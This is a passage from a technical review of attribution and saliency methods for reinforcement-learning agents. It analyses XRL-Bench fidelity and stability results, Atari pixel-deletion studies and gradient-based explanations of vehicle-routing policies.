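| DeepSHAP | 0.337 / 0.493 | 0.188 / 0.663 | 0.377 / 0.740 | 0.542 / 0.472 |
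| GradientSHAP | 0.326 / 0.523 | 0.203 / 0.614 | 0.268 / 0.827 | 0.631 / 0.517 |
| IG | 0.323 / 0.522 | 0.203 / 0.618 | 0.260 / 0.837 | 0.609 / 0.511 |
| SARFA | 0.361 / 0.709 | 0.388 / 0.363 | 0.602 / 0.558 | 0.593 / **0.573** |
| Blur-based saliency | 0.364 / 0.687 | 0.382 / 0.353 | 0.556 / 0.574 | 0.584 / 0.565 |
| LIME | 0.215 / 0.779 | 0.323 / 0.472 | 0.613 / 0.564 | 0.559 / 0.511 |

The second gives PGI, where high is good, and then PGU, where low is good.

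| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | CartPole | Flappy Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.905 / 0.662 | 5.258 / 4.895 | 0.452 / 0.522 | 3.019 / **1.685** |
| DeepSHAP | 0.790 / 0.712 | 5.988 / 4.321 | 0.651 / 0.324 | 2.970 / 1.759 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.766 / 0.690 | 5.963 / 4.317 | **0.655** / 0.312 | 2.953 / 1.792 |
| IG | 0.808 / 0.688 | 5.930 / 4.375 | 0.654 / **0.311** | **3.104** / 1.738 |
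| SARFA | 0.952 / 0.665 | 4.953 / 5.169 | 0.503 / 0.569 | 2.598 / 2.671 |
| Blur-based saliency | 0.951 / 0.680 | 4.847 / 5.528 | 0.411 / 0.569 | 2.568 / 2.639 |
| LIME | **0.954** / **0.274** | **6.179** / **3.755** | 0.646 / 0.329 | 3.017 / 2.038 |

TabularSHAP wins seven of the eight comparisons on AIM and AUM, but only one of the eight on PGI and PGU. LIME wins four of the PGI and PGU comparisons, and IG and GradientSHAP split the other three.

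Some of the leads are tiny, such as TabularSHAP's over LIME on AIM in Dunk City (0.214 against 0.215). Even if all 18,889 recorded states were independent, the sampling error of each score could be as large as 0.003, so this is a tie. Several leads on PGI and PGU are no bigger, such as IG's over GradientSHAP on CartPole (0.311 against 0.312). TabularSHAP's lead on AIM in CartPole is much larger, at 0.134 against 0.260 for the next best method.

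Xiong and colleagues conclude from AIM and AUM that a minority of the features is enough to reproduce most of an agent's decisions. The Dunk City results partly support this. If the agent's agreement with its original actions never rises as more features are masked, an AUM of 0.894 means that the agent still takes the same action in at least 79% of states when half the features are masked. How many more features could be masked before most decisions change depends on the shape of the curve, which they did not publish.

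### Comparing the methods with chance

Although the benchmark has no random ranking, the table itself gives a rough idea of how one would score. As with deletion and insertion under a single mask, a random ranking should get the same score on AIM as on AUM, apart from noise, and likewise the same on PGI as on PGU. Subtracting AIM from AUM gives a number that is about 0 for a random ranking and positive for an informative one:

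| Method | Dunk City | Lunar Lander | CartPole | Flappy Bird |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TabularSHAP | 0.680 | 0.577 | 0.826 | 0.235 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.156 | 0.475 | 0.363 | −0.070 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.197 | 0.411 | 0.559 | −0.114 |
| IG | 0.199 | 0.415 | 0.577 | −0.098 |
| SARFA | 0.348 | −0.025 | −0.044 | −0.020 |
| Blur-based saliency | 0.323 | −0.029 | 0.018 | −0.019 |
| LIME | 0.564 | 0.149 | −0.049 | −0.048 |

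Keeping the better of two rankings inflates these gaps, so a small positive gap is weak evidence, and a negative one is slightly worse than it looks. TabularSHAP is the only method clearly above chance in all four games. SARFA and blur-based saliency are at about chance level in every game except Dunk City. Their PGI is also lower than their PGU in Lunar Lander, CartPole and Flappy Bird, so noise on the features they ranked lowest moved the output more than noise on the features they ranked highest. Their poor results in these three games may be due to a failed adaptation to tabular inputs, and are weak evidence about perturbation methods in general.

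The contrast between tests is most striking in CartPole. TabularSHAP is far ahead on AIM and AUM, but its PGI (0.452) is lower than its PGU (0.522), so it does worse than chance on the noise test. LIME is slightly below chance on AIM and AUM but close to the best methods on PGI and PGU. Both methods explain the same agent on the same recorded states, so which one is more faithful depends on the test.

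Xiong and colleagues attribute TabularSHAP's average results on PGI and PGU to uncertainty in the perturbations, and write that the idea of perturbation lacks a solid theoretical framework. The design of the metrics suggests more specific explanations. AIM and AUM remove a feature completely and record the chosen action, whereas PGI and PGU change it slightly and record the network's output for that action. TabularSHAP's surrogate is trained only on chosen actions, so it should do better on metrics that record actions. A DQN's output also includes the value of the state, which is not in the surrogate's training data. Because the two pairs of metrics differ in both the size of the change and the output recorded, the benchmark results don't show which difference matters. Masking features and recording the Q-value would help to separate them.

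Xiong and colleagues say they used a small amount of Gaussian noise, but they don't give its size or say whether they scaled it to each feature. In CartPole, noise of 0.1 would be almost half the angle's limit of 0.21 radians, but only 4% of the position's limit of 2.4 units. Without scaling, PGI would favour any method that happened to rank the angle first.

### Checking the text against the table

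In Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps. The discussion of this environment has its main comparison backwards. Xiong and colleagues write that the six methods other than TabularSHAP failed to find the important features, because their AUM "consistently surpassed" their AIM. A good method should have a higher AUM than AIM. In the table, those six methods have a lower AUM than AIM, and TabularSHAP has a higher one. The conclusion fits the table, so the sentence probably swaps the two metrics.

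But the other six methods may have failed more because of the mask than because of their rankings. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP, IG and LIME all have a much higher PGI than PGU in this game, so their rankings contain information about the agent. An input of zeros is also not neutral for this agent. Across the six methods, masking changed the action in 37% to 53% of cases. The agent flapped in only about 9% of the original states, so changes from flapping to doing nothing can account for at most 9 percentage points. In at least 28% of cases, then, the zeros made the agent flap when it had originally done nothing.

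CartPole's scores show a similar effect. An agent that keeps the cart near the centre pushes left about as often as right, so a push chosen without any information would match the original about half the time. TabularSHAP's AIM of 0.134 means masking usually reversed the push. Suppose the pole leans right but is already swinging back to the left, and the agent pushes right. Masking the lean leaves only the swing, which calls for a push to the left. A signed ranking removes the features that favour an action and leaves those that oppose it, which can produce a low AIM.

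The same scores also cast doubt on the phrase "all values of K". If the curves ran from no masked features to all four and were integrated with the trapezoid rule, the unmasked state, where the action never changes, would contribute 0.125 to AIM and leave 0.009 for everything else. The AIM and AUM curves must have the same value once all four features are masked. But the AIM score would require the agent to keep its action in at most 7% of states at that point, while TabularSHAP's AUM of 0.960 would require at least 68%. Xiong and colleagues must have used a narrower range or a different rule, and anyone comparing new results with theirs needs to know which.

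XRL-Bench's explanation for SARFA's poor results also does not fit how SARFA works. The paper says that SARFA, like blur-based saliency, measures changes across all the actions, whereas PGI and PGU measure changes only in the chosen one. Yet it correctly introduces SARFA as a method that focuses on the chosen action. In CartPole and Flappy Bird, which have only two actions, SARFA's correction for the other actions has no effect.

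Finally, XRL-Bench calls the performance of SARFA, blur-based saliency and LIME "subpar", which is wrong for Dunk City, the largest and most realistic of the four environments. There, SARFA and blur-based saliency beat DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and IG on AUM (0.709 and 0.687 against 0.493 to 0.523), on PGI (about 0.95 against 0.77 to 0.81) and narrowly on PGU. The gradient-based methods led only on AIM. LIME did better still, with two wins, a near-tie and a second place on the four metrics.

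One possible reason is that some of the game's features are categories, such as player IDs. DeepSHAP, GradientSHAP and IG rely on how the output responds as a feature moves between two values, but there are no meaningful values between player IDs 7 and 8. Xiong and colleagues do not explain how these methods assigned importance to an ID. Dunk City is also the only one of the four games with an actor-critic agent, so the type of agent could be responsible instead.

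### Stability and running time

The benchmark's fifth metric, relative input stability (RIS), measures how much an explanation changes when the state changes slightly:

RIS = the largest value, over nearby states, of (percentage change in the explanation) / (percentage change in the state)

A lower RIS is better. DeepSHAP had the lowest RIS in Lunar Lander (2.623) and Flappy Bird (7.355), IG had the lowest in CartPole (13.713), and TabularSHAP had the lowest in Dunk City (1.023). Xiong and colleagues rate DeepSHAP as the most stable overall and call the perturbation methods unsatisfactory. Their criticism of the perturbation methods is fair for CartPole, where SARFA and blur-based saliency both scored above 54. In Dunk City, however, SARFA came second with 1.071, ahead of all three gradient-based methods.

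Because RIS uses percentage changes, features with almost no importance can dominate it. An attribution that rises from 0.001 to 0.003 counts as a 200% change, the same as a rise from 1 to 3. TabularSHAP's score in CartPole was 30.734, more than twice IG's. This may be because a decision tree's output jumps when an input crosses a threshold, so a small change in the input can change the attributions abruptly.

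TabularSHAP has a speed advantage only when there are many features. In Lunar Lander, all seven methods took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation on a desktop computer. In Dunk City, TabularSHAP could explain every recorded state in about a minute, while GradientSHAP and LIME would need more than two days. The published times are per explanation, so they presumably exclude the time TabularSHAP first needs to record the agent's play and train the tree ensemble.

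### Finding a bug in Naraka: Bladepoint

Xiong and colleagues applied TabularSHAP to a bug in the game Naraka: Bladepoint that made bots repeat a basic attack before using a skill called ShengLong. Engineers would normally guess at a cause, change something and retrain the bot, which can take a long time.

They first checked what generally led the bots to use ShengLong. The five most important features were whether the skill was available, the player's position in a combo sequence, whether the player's health was high, whether another skill, Shock, was available, and whether the opponent was on the ground. These matched what the engineers expected, so they took the policy to be working normally overall.

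They then looked at one episode in which the bot used the basic attack at steps 10 and 11 and ShengLong at step 12. For step 11, they explained the choice of the basic attack and also asked which inputs had counted against ShengLong. This led them to the input that wrongly marked the skill as unavailable, and then to the programming error. Once they fixed the error, the bots learned to use ShengLong after a single attack.

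The explanation identified the right input, so the engineers didn't have to look for a fault in the policy or the reward. This case is still weak evidence that TabularSHAP is better than other methods, because nobody tried another method on the same bug or asked an engineer to find it without an explanation. The bug was also easy to trace, since a flag that determines whether a skill can be used should stand out in any reasonable attribution.

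XRL-Bench's own masking test would not have measured the value of this explanation. AIM masks features with 0, and the flag was already 0 at step 11. If TabularSHAP had ranked the flag first, the first step of the test would have left the agent's input unchanged and would not have improved TabularSHAP's score, even though this was the feature that led to the bug.

### Since 2024

The paper appeared in 2024 at KDD, a data-mining conference. The project's page has leaderboards that other researchers can join, but the results Xiong and colleagues list there are the same as those in the paper, for the same methods.

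Later work has used the benchmark's ideas more than its tests. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024) adopts its distinction between fidelity and stability in a study of agents that schedule factory work. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024), which introduces an attribution method called VisionMask, instead takes its metrics from LATEC, a general benchmark for explanations, and uses deletion and insertion curves. A year after XRL-Bench came out, *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still listed the lack of standardised benchmarks as an obstacle to comparing research.

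*ReShap* (2026) applies SHAP to trained agents, starting with CartPole, and uses the attributions to build simpler policies that people can read. It then compares the performance of these policies with that of the original agents. One of its agents took the same action throughout a recorded run of Ms. Pac-Man, and its SHAP attributions were almost zero. This result is correct when the actions don't vary, but it also shows how much a method that learns from recorded actions depends on the variety in the recording.

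In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose what is in effect a controlled version of the Naraka case. They would break an agent on purpose, for example by making a temperature sensor read 5°C too high, and give it to an AI coding agent along with one explanation method. The coding agent could use the method repeatedly within a set budget, and the score would be how well the repaired agent performed. A control group would get no explanation method. This control matters because, as they note, an earlier benchmark for explanations of language models found that none of the methods beat having no explanation. The proposal was published in August 2026 and has no results so far.

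Rachum and colleagues also cite XRL-Bench as an example of the view that understanding a complex model means building a simpler one with similar results. That view fits TabularSHAP's surrogate better than it fits the benchmark. None of the four fidelity metrics measures how closely the surrogate imitates the agent, and Xiong and colleagues do not report the surrogate's accuracy.

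## Gradient-based against perturbation methods on Breakout and Pong

On tabular inputs, neither gradient-based nor perturbation methods led consistently. Xiong and colleagues also tested both kinds on the Atari games Breakout and Pong, and concluded that gradient-based methods "significantly" outperform perturbation methods there. Their figures support this better for Breakout than for Pong, and part of the lead in Breakout may come from the mask. In a master's thesis at the Hamburg University of Applied Sciences, *Evaluating Saliency Map Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Helmboldt (2022) tested different methods on Breakout and found that some of each kind did well and others did badly.

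### From a list of numbers to a screen

Unlike CartPole's four features, a single pixel rarely has meaning by itself. Masking one pixel of a paddle leaves the paddle recognizable, so every pixel of an object can look unimportant when masked alone, like each sensor in the braking example. Stacked frames add to the redundancy, because the ball appears in all of them. Most perturbation methods therefore alter whole regions. The fidelity tests still mask pixels in ranked order, which can scatter black dots over the screen in patterns that never occur in play.

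The effect of a black mask depends on the game. Breakout's background is black, so masking can delete the ball, but masking an empty spot changes nothing. The test then cannot detect whether the agent relies on that spot being empty, even though a ball there might require a different move. Pong's court is brown, so a black mask shows the agent something it has never seen.

Greydanus and colleagues chose blur to make an object's position less certain without removing it, but blur nearly erases very small objects. The Breakout ball is only a pixel or two wide at the resolution the agent receives, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels reduces a single bright pixel on black to about 2% of its brightness. The same blur hardly changes the middle of a large block of one colour, so blur-based scores for the ball and the bricks measure the effects of quite different changes.

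Testing explanations on pixels also takes a lot of computation. A state of 3 by 84 by 84 contains 21,168 numbers. If each counts as a feature, masking them in steps of ten takes about 2,100 runs of the network per state. For the 3,776 Breakout states in XRL-Bench, that is about 8 million runs to compute one metric for one ranking.

### XRL-Bench's image results

Xiong and colleagues compared five methods on those Breakout states and on 4,000 from Pong, with one DQN agent per game. They left out TabularSHAP and LIME. They do not say whether the 3 in the state size stands for colours or successive frames. If it stands for colours, the agent sees a single frame and cannot tell which way the ball is moving.

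The protocol was the same as for tabular inputs, except that the areas were computed at every tenth K. Lower is better for AIM and PGU, higher is better for AUM and PGI, and the best values are in bold.

| Method | Breakout AIM / AUM | Breakout PGI / PGU | Pong AIM / AUM | Pong PGI / PGU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSHAP | **0.162** / 0.630 | 1.748 / **0.347** | **0.111** / 0.160 | 2.271 / **0.699** |
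| GradientSHAP | 0.260 / **0.655** | 1.755 / 0.384 | 0.114 / 0.153 | **2.453** / 1.164 |
| IG | 0.292 / 0.652 | **1.812** / 0.364 | 0.128 / **0.169** | 2.213 / 0.770 |
| SARFA | 0.253 / 0.270 | 1.225 / 0.991 | 0.147 / 0.148 | 2.375 / 1.500 |
| Blur-based saliency | 0.258 / 0.387 | 1.370 / 0.621 | 0.148 / 0.150 | 2.346 / 1.077 |

A gradient-based method comes first on every metric in both games. Pairing each of the three gradient-based methods with each of the two perturbation methods gives 48 comparisons, and the gradient-based method wins 39. Four of the nine losses are on AIM in Breakout, where SARFA and blur-based saliency score slightly better than GradientSHAP and clearly better than IG. Another four are on PGI in Pong, where both perturbation methods beat DeepSHAP and IG. The ninth is on PGU in Pong, where blur-based saliency beats GradientSHAP.

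So the direction of the claim is right, but "significantly" is too strong. The benchmark has no error bars or significance tests. Even if all the Breakout states were independent, the sampling error of an AIM near 0.26 could be as large as 0.007, so SARFA, blur-based saliency and GradientSHAP are tied on that metric. The scoring also favoured the gradient-based methods, because it kept the better of their signed and absolute rankings on each metric, while SARFA and blur-based saliency had only one ranking each.

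The largest gap is in AUM on Breakout, where the gradient-based methods score 0.63 to 0.66 and the others score 0.27 and 0.39. The black background may explain much of this gap. With a black reference, IG gives every black pixel a score of 0. Ranking by absolute value puts these pixels last, and AUM masks them first. Because the mask is also black, the input does not change until the masking reaches a coloured pixel. Most of a Breakout screen is black, so IG could score above 0.5 even if it ranked the coloured pixels at random. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP have the same advantage wherever their references are black. SARFA can also give coloured pixels a score of 0, so they mix with background pixels at the bottom of the ranking.

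XRL-Bench does not specify the references, so the size of this effect is unknown. But in Pong, where masking the background with black does change the input, the gap in AUM almost disappears, and all five methods score between 0.148 and 0.169.

Those Pong scores are close to what an agent would get by ignoring the screen. Once every pixel is black, the agent receives the same input in every state and always takes the same action. If the six actions were equally common, that action would match the original in one state in six, or 0.167. The curves must have dropped to about this level almost immediately, whichever pixels were blacked out first. Pong's six actions also amount to only three moves, each with or without the fire button, so a slight disturbance may switch the agent between two versions of the same move and still count as a changed action.

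The noise test separates the methods from chance much better than the black mask does. In Pong, blur-based saliency has almost the same AIM and AUM (0.148 and 0.150), as a random ranking would, but its PGI is more than twice its PGU. Its maps contain information about the agent that the black mask failed to detect.

Xiong and colleagues take the strong AIM and AUM results of DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP as evidence of SHAP's "robust theoretical foundation", and they rank IG next. But IG has a higher AUM than DeepSHAP in both games, so DeepSHAP leads IG only on AIM, and neither metric tests the axioms behind Shapley values. The gradient-based methods also differ widely in stability. On RIS, where lower is better, DeepSHAP scored 0.044 in Pong and GradientSHAP scored 5.490, the worst of the five methods. GradientSHAP was also the least stable in Breakout, perhaps because it draws its references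 at random.

### Deleting pixels while the agent plays

Helmboldt measured how badly an agent plays when it cannot see the pixels that a saliency map ranks as most important. At every time step, the program computed the map from the unaltered screen and blackened the top-ranked pixels in all four stacked frames. The agent then chose its action from the altered frames. The share of blackened pixels was fixed within each episode and went up to about 10%. A method's result is the smallest share at which the agent's score fell to 5% of normal.

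For the stronger agent, 5% is about the level of random play. It collected 100 rewards per episode (after clipping each to at most 1), while 99% of 1,000 episodes of random play collected 5 or fewer. Both agents were double DQNs, a refinement of the DQN, with identical networks. The one trained with a signal that marked each lost life as an ending reached a game score of 380, while the one trained without it reached only 38.

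The thesis covers eight methods. Five work backwards through the network:

- Plain gradients, which need one pass.
- SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over 50 noisy copies of the screen.
- GradCAM, which combines the outputs of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients, and enlarges the resulting coarse map.
- Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM map by the plain gradients.
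- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which the thesis groups with the gradient methods although it uses different rules.

LRP divides the chosen action's Q-value among the neurons one layer down, in proportion to what each contributed, then repeats this layer by layer. If a neuron with a relevance of 8 received 3 from one input and 1 from another, the inputs get relevances of 6 and 2. At the first layer, Helmboldt replaced the pixel values with 1 so that black pixels would not automatically get a relevance of 0.

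The other three methods are RISE, with 8,000 masks per screen, and two versions of LIME, one dividing the screen into superpixels with Quickshift and the other with Felzenszwalb.

| Method | Deletion needed, weaker agent | Deletion needed, stronger agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LRP | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| RISE | 1.2% | 1.4% |
| Plain gradients | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Guided GradCAM | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| LIME (Felzenszwalb) | 2.0% | 4.6% |
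| LIME (Quickshift) | not reached | 1.4% |
| GradCAM | not reached | 2.7% |
| SmoothGrad | not reached | not reached |

LRP ranked first for both agents. For the stronger agent, deleting about 35 of the 7,056 pixels in each frame was enough to lower the score, which never recovered when more pixels were deleted. Deleting pixels according to LRP's maps removed the ball completely, along with a few pixels of the paddle. Using plain gradients instead removed the ball in only some frames, so it seemed to flicker.

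Most of the other differences are less certain, because Helmboldt ran only one episode for each combination of agent, method and share of pixels deleted. Many of the curves swing up and down, and the weaker agent sometimes scored twice its normal result with pixels missing. A method can therefore rank well because of a chance dip below 5%. LRP's 0.3% came from such a dip, since the weaker agent's score later rose as high as 35% of normal. For the stronger agent, the score under RISE first fell below 5% at 1.4% of the pixels but stayed there only from 4.6%. Under plain gradients, it first fell below 5% at 1.5% and stayed there from 4%, so the two methods are too close to rank. The thesis also has no random deletions for comparison, so it is unclear how much deleting any 1.5% of the pixels would lower the score.

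The computation required makes it difficult to run more episodes. The perturbation methods took about 30 times as long per map as the gradient-based ones, which were fast enough to keep up with the game. The test needs a new map at every step of every episode, so a 1,000-step episode with RISE would require 8 million runs of the network for a single point on the curve.

SmoothGrad ranked last partly because of the mask. It often marked the empty area below the bricks, which was already black, so painting it black changed nothing. Helmboldt suspects that the added noise produced large gradients there. That may be right, but the agent could also be sensitive to whether something appears in that area, which a black mask cannot test.

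LRP's success on this test does not show that it can explain why the agent moved left instead of right. Deleting the ball spoils every decision, so a program that found the ball on every screen without using the agent's network would probably do about as well. Huber's thesis found that a version of LRP distinguished poorly between actions in Pac-Man.

### The ball and the bricks

The gradient-based methods mostly marked the ball, the paddle and the lower bricks, while RISE and LIME marked patches or rows of bricks higher up. The agents could not play on without those higher bricks, although a person could. Deleting about 100 brick pixels marked by RISE ruined the stronger agent's play, even though the ball and paddle were still visible. Helmboldt concludes that both kinds of map are correct and recommends using LRP together with RISE.

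The agent might have failed only because a hole in the wall looked unfamiliar. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) provides better evidence that DQNs depend on the bricks. Beylier, Selder and colleagues trained ten Breakout agents with each of four algorithms and added up the LRP relevance of each object. Bricks received about 60% of the relevance in the DQN and a related algorithm, and about 20% in the other two, which were of a different type. When the bricks' colour was changed, the first two lost nearly all their reward and the others were unaffected. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the wall and the score display had no measurable effect on any of the four.

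LRP highlighted the bricks in one study and the ball in the other. Both results can be right, because an object can have more relevance in total but less per pixel. Suppose the bricks have 60% of the relevance spread over 1,000 pixels (0.06% each), and the ball has 10% on 5 pixels (2% each). A deletion test removes the ball first, even though the bricks have six times as much relevance in total. Using plain gradients, SmoothGrad and blur-based saliency, Beylier and colleagues also found that the DQNs favoured bricks, so gradient-based and perturbation methods disagree less about whole objects than Helmboldt's pixel rankings suggest.

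LRP was chosen as the main method because it concentrated relevance on objects. In a custom version of Pong, the other three methods each assigned more than 60% of the relevance to the background. Concentrating on objects makes LRP maps easier to read, but it is weak evidence of fidelity, since an agent may well depend on empty space.

### Other image comparisons

No method appears in both XRL-Bench's image tests and Helmboldt's thesis, so their results do not contradict each other. XRL-Bench's perturbation methods were SARFA and blur-based saliency, which may not represent other perturbation methods. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* compared these two with RISE and LIME in six visual environments. On insertion, where higher scores are better, RISE and LIME both outscored SARFA and blur-based saliency in four of the six environments, including all three Atari games. In Seaquest, for example,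 RISE scored 29.0% and LIME 21.4%, against 8.7% for SARFA and 7.9% for blur-based saliency. Deletion results were mixed, with SARFA narrowly ahead of RISE in Seaquest. The paper tested no gradient-based methods.

It also tried four masks for its own method, VisionMask, on Super Mario Bros. A black mask gave the best deletion score (16.8%) and the worst insertion score (51.7%). Compared with black, a mask in the game's background colour improved the insertion score to 67.5% but worsened the deletion score to 20.4%.

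More recent comparisons use robot policies, which mostly learn from demonstrations instead of rewards. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) compared IG with a perturbation method on four policies that navigate by camera and written instructions. They marked the important regions by hand for 200 decisions. Between 48% and 66% of the perturbation method's top 1% of pixels fell inside these regions, compared with 42% to 52% for IG. The perturbation method's lead shrank as they included more pixels, and at the top 50%, IG was slightly ahead for three of the four policies. This comparison measures plausibility, meaning agreement with human judgement, rather than fidelity.

 

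*GRAF-VLA* (Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis, 2026) tested fidelity by masking and restoring patches of the camera image while a simulated robot worked. Its gradient-weighted maps beat random regions of the same size on two sets of tasks. They also beat maps made from the network's attention weights, on one set until the effect levelled off and on the other only when the robot kept more than half the patches. The study did not include perturbation methods.

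None of these tests can check a map against the network's true workings, because those are unknown. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) presents a system whose workings are fully known, a software version of the Atari 2600 console that gradients can pass through. It matched a standard emulator exactly on 64 games. A researcher could use an attribution method to identify which byte of memory determined a pixel, then check the answer against the program. But the console's own logic has no useful gradients, so the software uses approximate ones, which could cause a gradient-based method to fail. So far, Maier and colleagues have only illustrated the gradients from the joystick to the screen and have not compared attribution methods.

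## Route-planning policies: equal fidelity scores, different explanations

In the tabular and Atari tests, methods that explained an agent differently usually got different fidelity scores. But in a July 2026 study of policies that plan delivery routes, Afifi found that plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT scored almost equally, even though they differed on which kind of constraint mattered most to the policies' choices.

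### The task and the six policies

The task is to route vehicles from a depot to customers and back while keeping the total distance short. The policy builds the routes one stop at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next stop and picks the most probable one.

Afifi's main test had 50 customers per problem. The total demand on each route must fit within the vehicle's capacity, and customers may have time windows. *RouteFinder* (2024) defines a time window as the period in which service must begin, so a vehicle that arrives early has to wait. These problems can also limit the length of each route, add pickups that go back to the depot, or let vehicles finish without returning.

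Each policy has an encoder, which turns the problem into internal numbers, and a decoder, which uses them to choose the next stop. Afifi combined three encoders with two decoders. ATT is a standard attention network, UNIMP is a graph network, and UNIMPMOE is a version of UNIMP with several specialised subnetworks. The Hard-Mask decoder rules out every stop that would break a constraint. The Recourse decoder rules out only customers the vehicles have already visited, and training penalises it for breaking the other constraints.

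The software interface came from *RL4CO* (Berto, Hua and colleagues, 2023), a library for training such policies. A common training algorithm is REINFORCE, which adjusts the network's weights in the direction

(R(a, x) − b(x)) × ∇ log π(a | x)

Here x is the problem, a is a complete set of routes, and R is the reward, minus the total distance. The baseline b is often the average reward of several solutions to the same problem, so training makes better-than-average solutions more likely. The reward depends only on the finished routes, so the training data contain no reasons for individual stops to check an explanation against.

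### Perturbing the top customers

The fidelity test covered 128 problems and three random seeds. At each step, an attribution method ranks the customers by how much they mattered to the policy's choice. Afifi perturbs the inputs of the top k customers and records two things:

flip@k = the share of decisions in which the policy now prefers a different stop

Δlogp@k = log π(a | s) − log π(a | s with the top k customers perturbed)

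Here a is the original choice and s is the original state. Higher is better for both metrics. The flip rate is closely related to AIM from XRL-Bench, which counts how often the action stays the same. AIM averages over a curve, and flip@1 is a single point on that curve.

With plain gradients, the six policies gave these results:

| Policy | flip@1 | flip@3 | flip@5 | Δlogp@1 | Δlogp@3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
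| ATT, Hard-Mask | 47.1% | 50.9% | 52.1% | 6.37 | 4.56 |
| ATT, Recourse | 47.4% | 49.9% | 51.8% | 6.00 | 3.62 |
| UNIMP, Hard-Mask | 46.8% | 47.4% | 47.4% | 7.28 | 5.29 |
| UNIMP, Recourse | 51.8% | 53.7% | 56.0% | 8.01 | 5.40 |
| UNIMPMOE, Hard-Mask | 46.3% | 49.3% | 51.0% | 7.15 | 5.27 |
| UNIMPMOE, Recourse | 48.7% | 49.7% | 52.7% | 7.41 | 4.93 |

Perturbing one customer out of 50 changes about half of all decisions. Afifi gives the range as 47% to 52%, though the lowest entry is 46.3%. Averaged over the six policies, the three attribution methods' scores differ by at most 0.02 on flip@1 and 0.20 on Δlogp@3.

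The log-probabilities help explain why the methods tie. If a choice survives the perturbation, it is still the most likely of at most 51 stops, so its probability is at least 1/51 and its log-probability has fallen by at most 3.9. For ATT with Hard-Mask, an average drop of 6.37 over all decisions therefore requires an average drop of at least 9.1 in the decisions that flipped, which means their original choices typically became about 9,000 times less likely. The most likely explanation is that the top-ranked customer is often the one the vehicle was about to visit. Any method that ranked this customer first would score about the same on flip@1, however it ranked the other 49.

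Perturbing three customers lowers the log-probability less than perturbing one, which can happen because the probabilities of the stops must sum to one. Suppose the policy's raw scores for three stops are 4, 2 and 0, and perturbing a customer lowers its score to −4. Perturbing the first customer reduces that stop's log-probability by 6.0. Perturbing the second as well lowers the score of the most likely alternative, so the total drop is only 3.9. A smaller Δlogp@3 therefore does not necessarily mean a worse ranking.

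The two measures can also disagree. Suppose one explanation's top customer lowers the chosen stop's probability from 0.9 to 0.0001 in one decision and has no effect in another. A second explanation's top customer lowers it from 0.9 to 0.3 in both decisions, and a single rival stop gains the difference. The first explanation has the larger average log-probability drop (4.6 against 1.1), but the second flips both decisions instead of one and has the larger average drop in plain probability (0.60 against 0.45). Shanklin and colleagues prove a similar result, that any two of three established faithfulness measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

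### Different main reasons

A dispatcher may care more about whether the vehicle was nearly full or a time window was about to close than about which customer mattered. Afifi therefore also added up each method's scores by constraint family, with an "other" category for features such as the state of the current route.

The three methods did not all rank the same family first. Under all three, the Recourse decoder shifted importance towards "other", by about 7 to 11 percentage points with plain gradients and integrated gradients and about 20 with DeepLIFT.

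Noise probably doesn't fully explain this disagreement. Afifi trained four copies of each policy from different random starts and compared their gradient explanations. With the ATT encoder, two copies had the same top family in 95% to 99% of comparisons. When another method consistently ranks a different family first for those policies, the difference must come mostly from the method. Agreement was lower with the graph encoders, at 81% to 89% under Hard-Mask and about 63% under Recourse. The top customer matched in only about half of the comparisons for any policy, but separately trained copies may really depend on different customers.

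One possible cause is the scale of the inputs. In the data that Berto and colleagues' library generates, demands lie between 0 and 1, while times can reach 4.6. Integrated gradients multiplies gradients by the input's distance from a reference value, while the plain gradient method does not. Suppose the log-probability of choosing a customer as the next stop changes by 2 for each unit of demand and by 1 for each unit of time, and the customer has a demand of 0.2 and a time of 3. The plain gradient scores are 2 for demand and 1 for time. With an all-zero reference, integrated gradients gives 0.4 and 3, so the order reverses. Both results are correct, because the plain gradient measures the effect of a small change in an input and integrated gradients measures the effect of changing it from zero to its actual value.

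The way the problem is encoded also affects the scores. In an earlier paper, *Constraint-Anchored Attribution* (2026), Afifi points out that a constraint family encoded by more numbers collects more gradient when the scores are summed, even if that constraint doesn't limit the solution. For example, a time window takes two numbers per customer, while a demand takes one.

That paper also tried to find out which family was right. It searched for a small change that flipped the decision but kept the problem valid, and used the family that changed most as the reference answer. Gradients multiplied by the inputs matched this reference in 75% of 344 cases on a routing problem with time windows, but in 35% of 281 cases on a problem where the vehicle collects prizes within a travel limit. Weighting each family by how much its constraints affect the best achievable objective value, estimated from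 a simplified version of the problem, raised these figures to 97% and 77%.

The reference answer also has limits. Its overall top family was location on the first problem and prizes on the second, under every measure of change that Afifi tried. A method that always gave those answers might therefore do well without using any information about the individual decision. Much like PGI, the reference also favours one kind of explanation over another, because it describes small changes near the current problem.

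### What the test cannot detect

The deletion test ranks whole customers, while the comparison of families adds up the same scores in a different direction. A made-up example with three customers shows how the results can come apart. Each cell gives the scores from two attribution methods, the first method's score before the second's:

| Customer | Capacity | Time window | Location | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
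| A | 5 / 1 | 1 / 5 | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 |
| B | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 4 / 4 |
| C | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 2 |
| Total | 8 / 2 | 2 / 8 | 4 / 4 | 14 / 14 |

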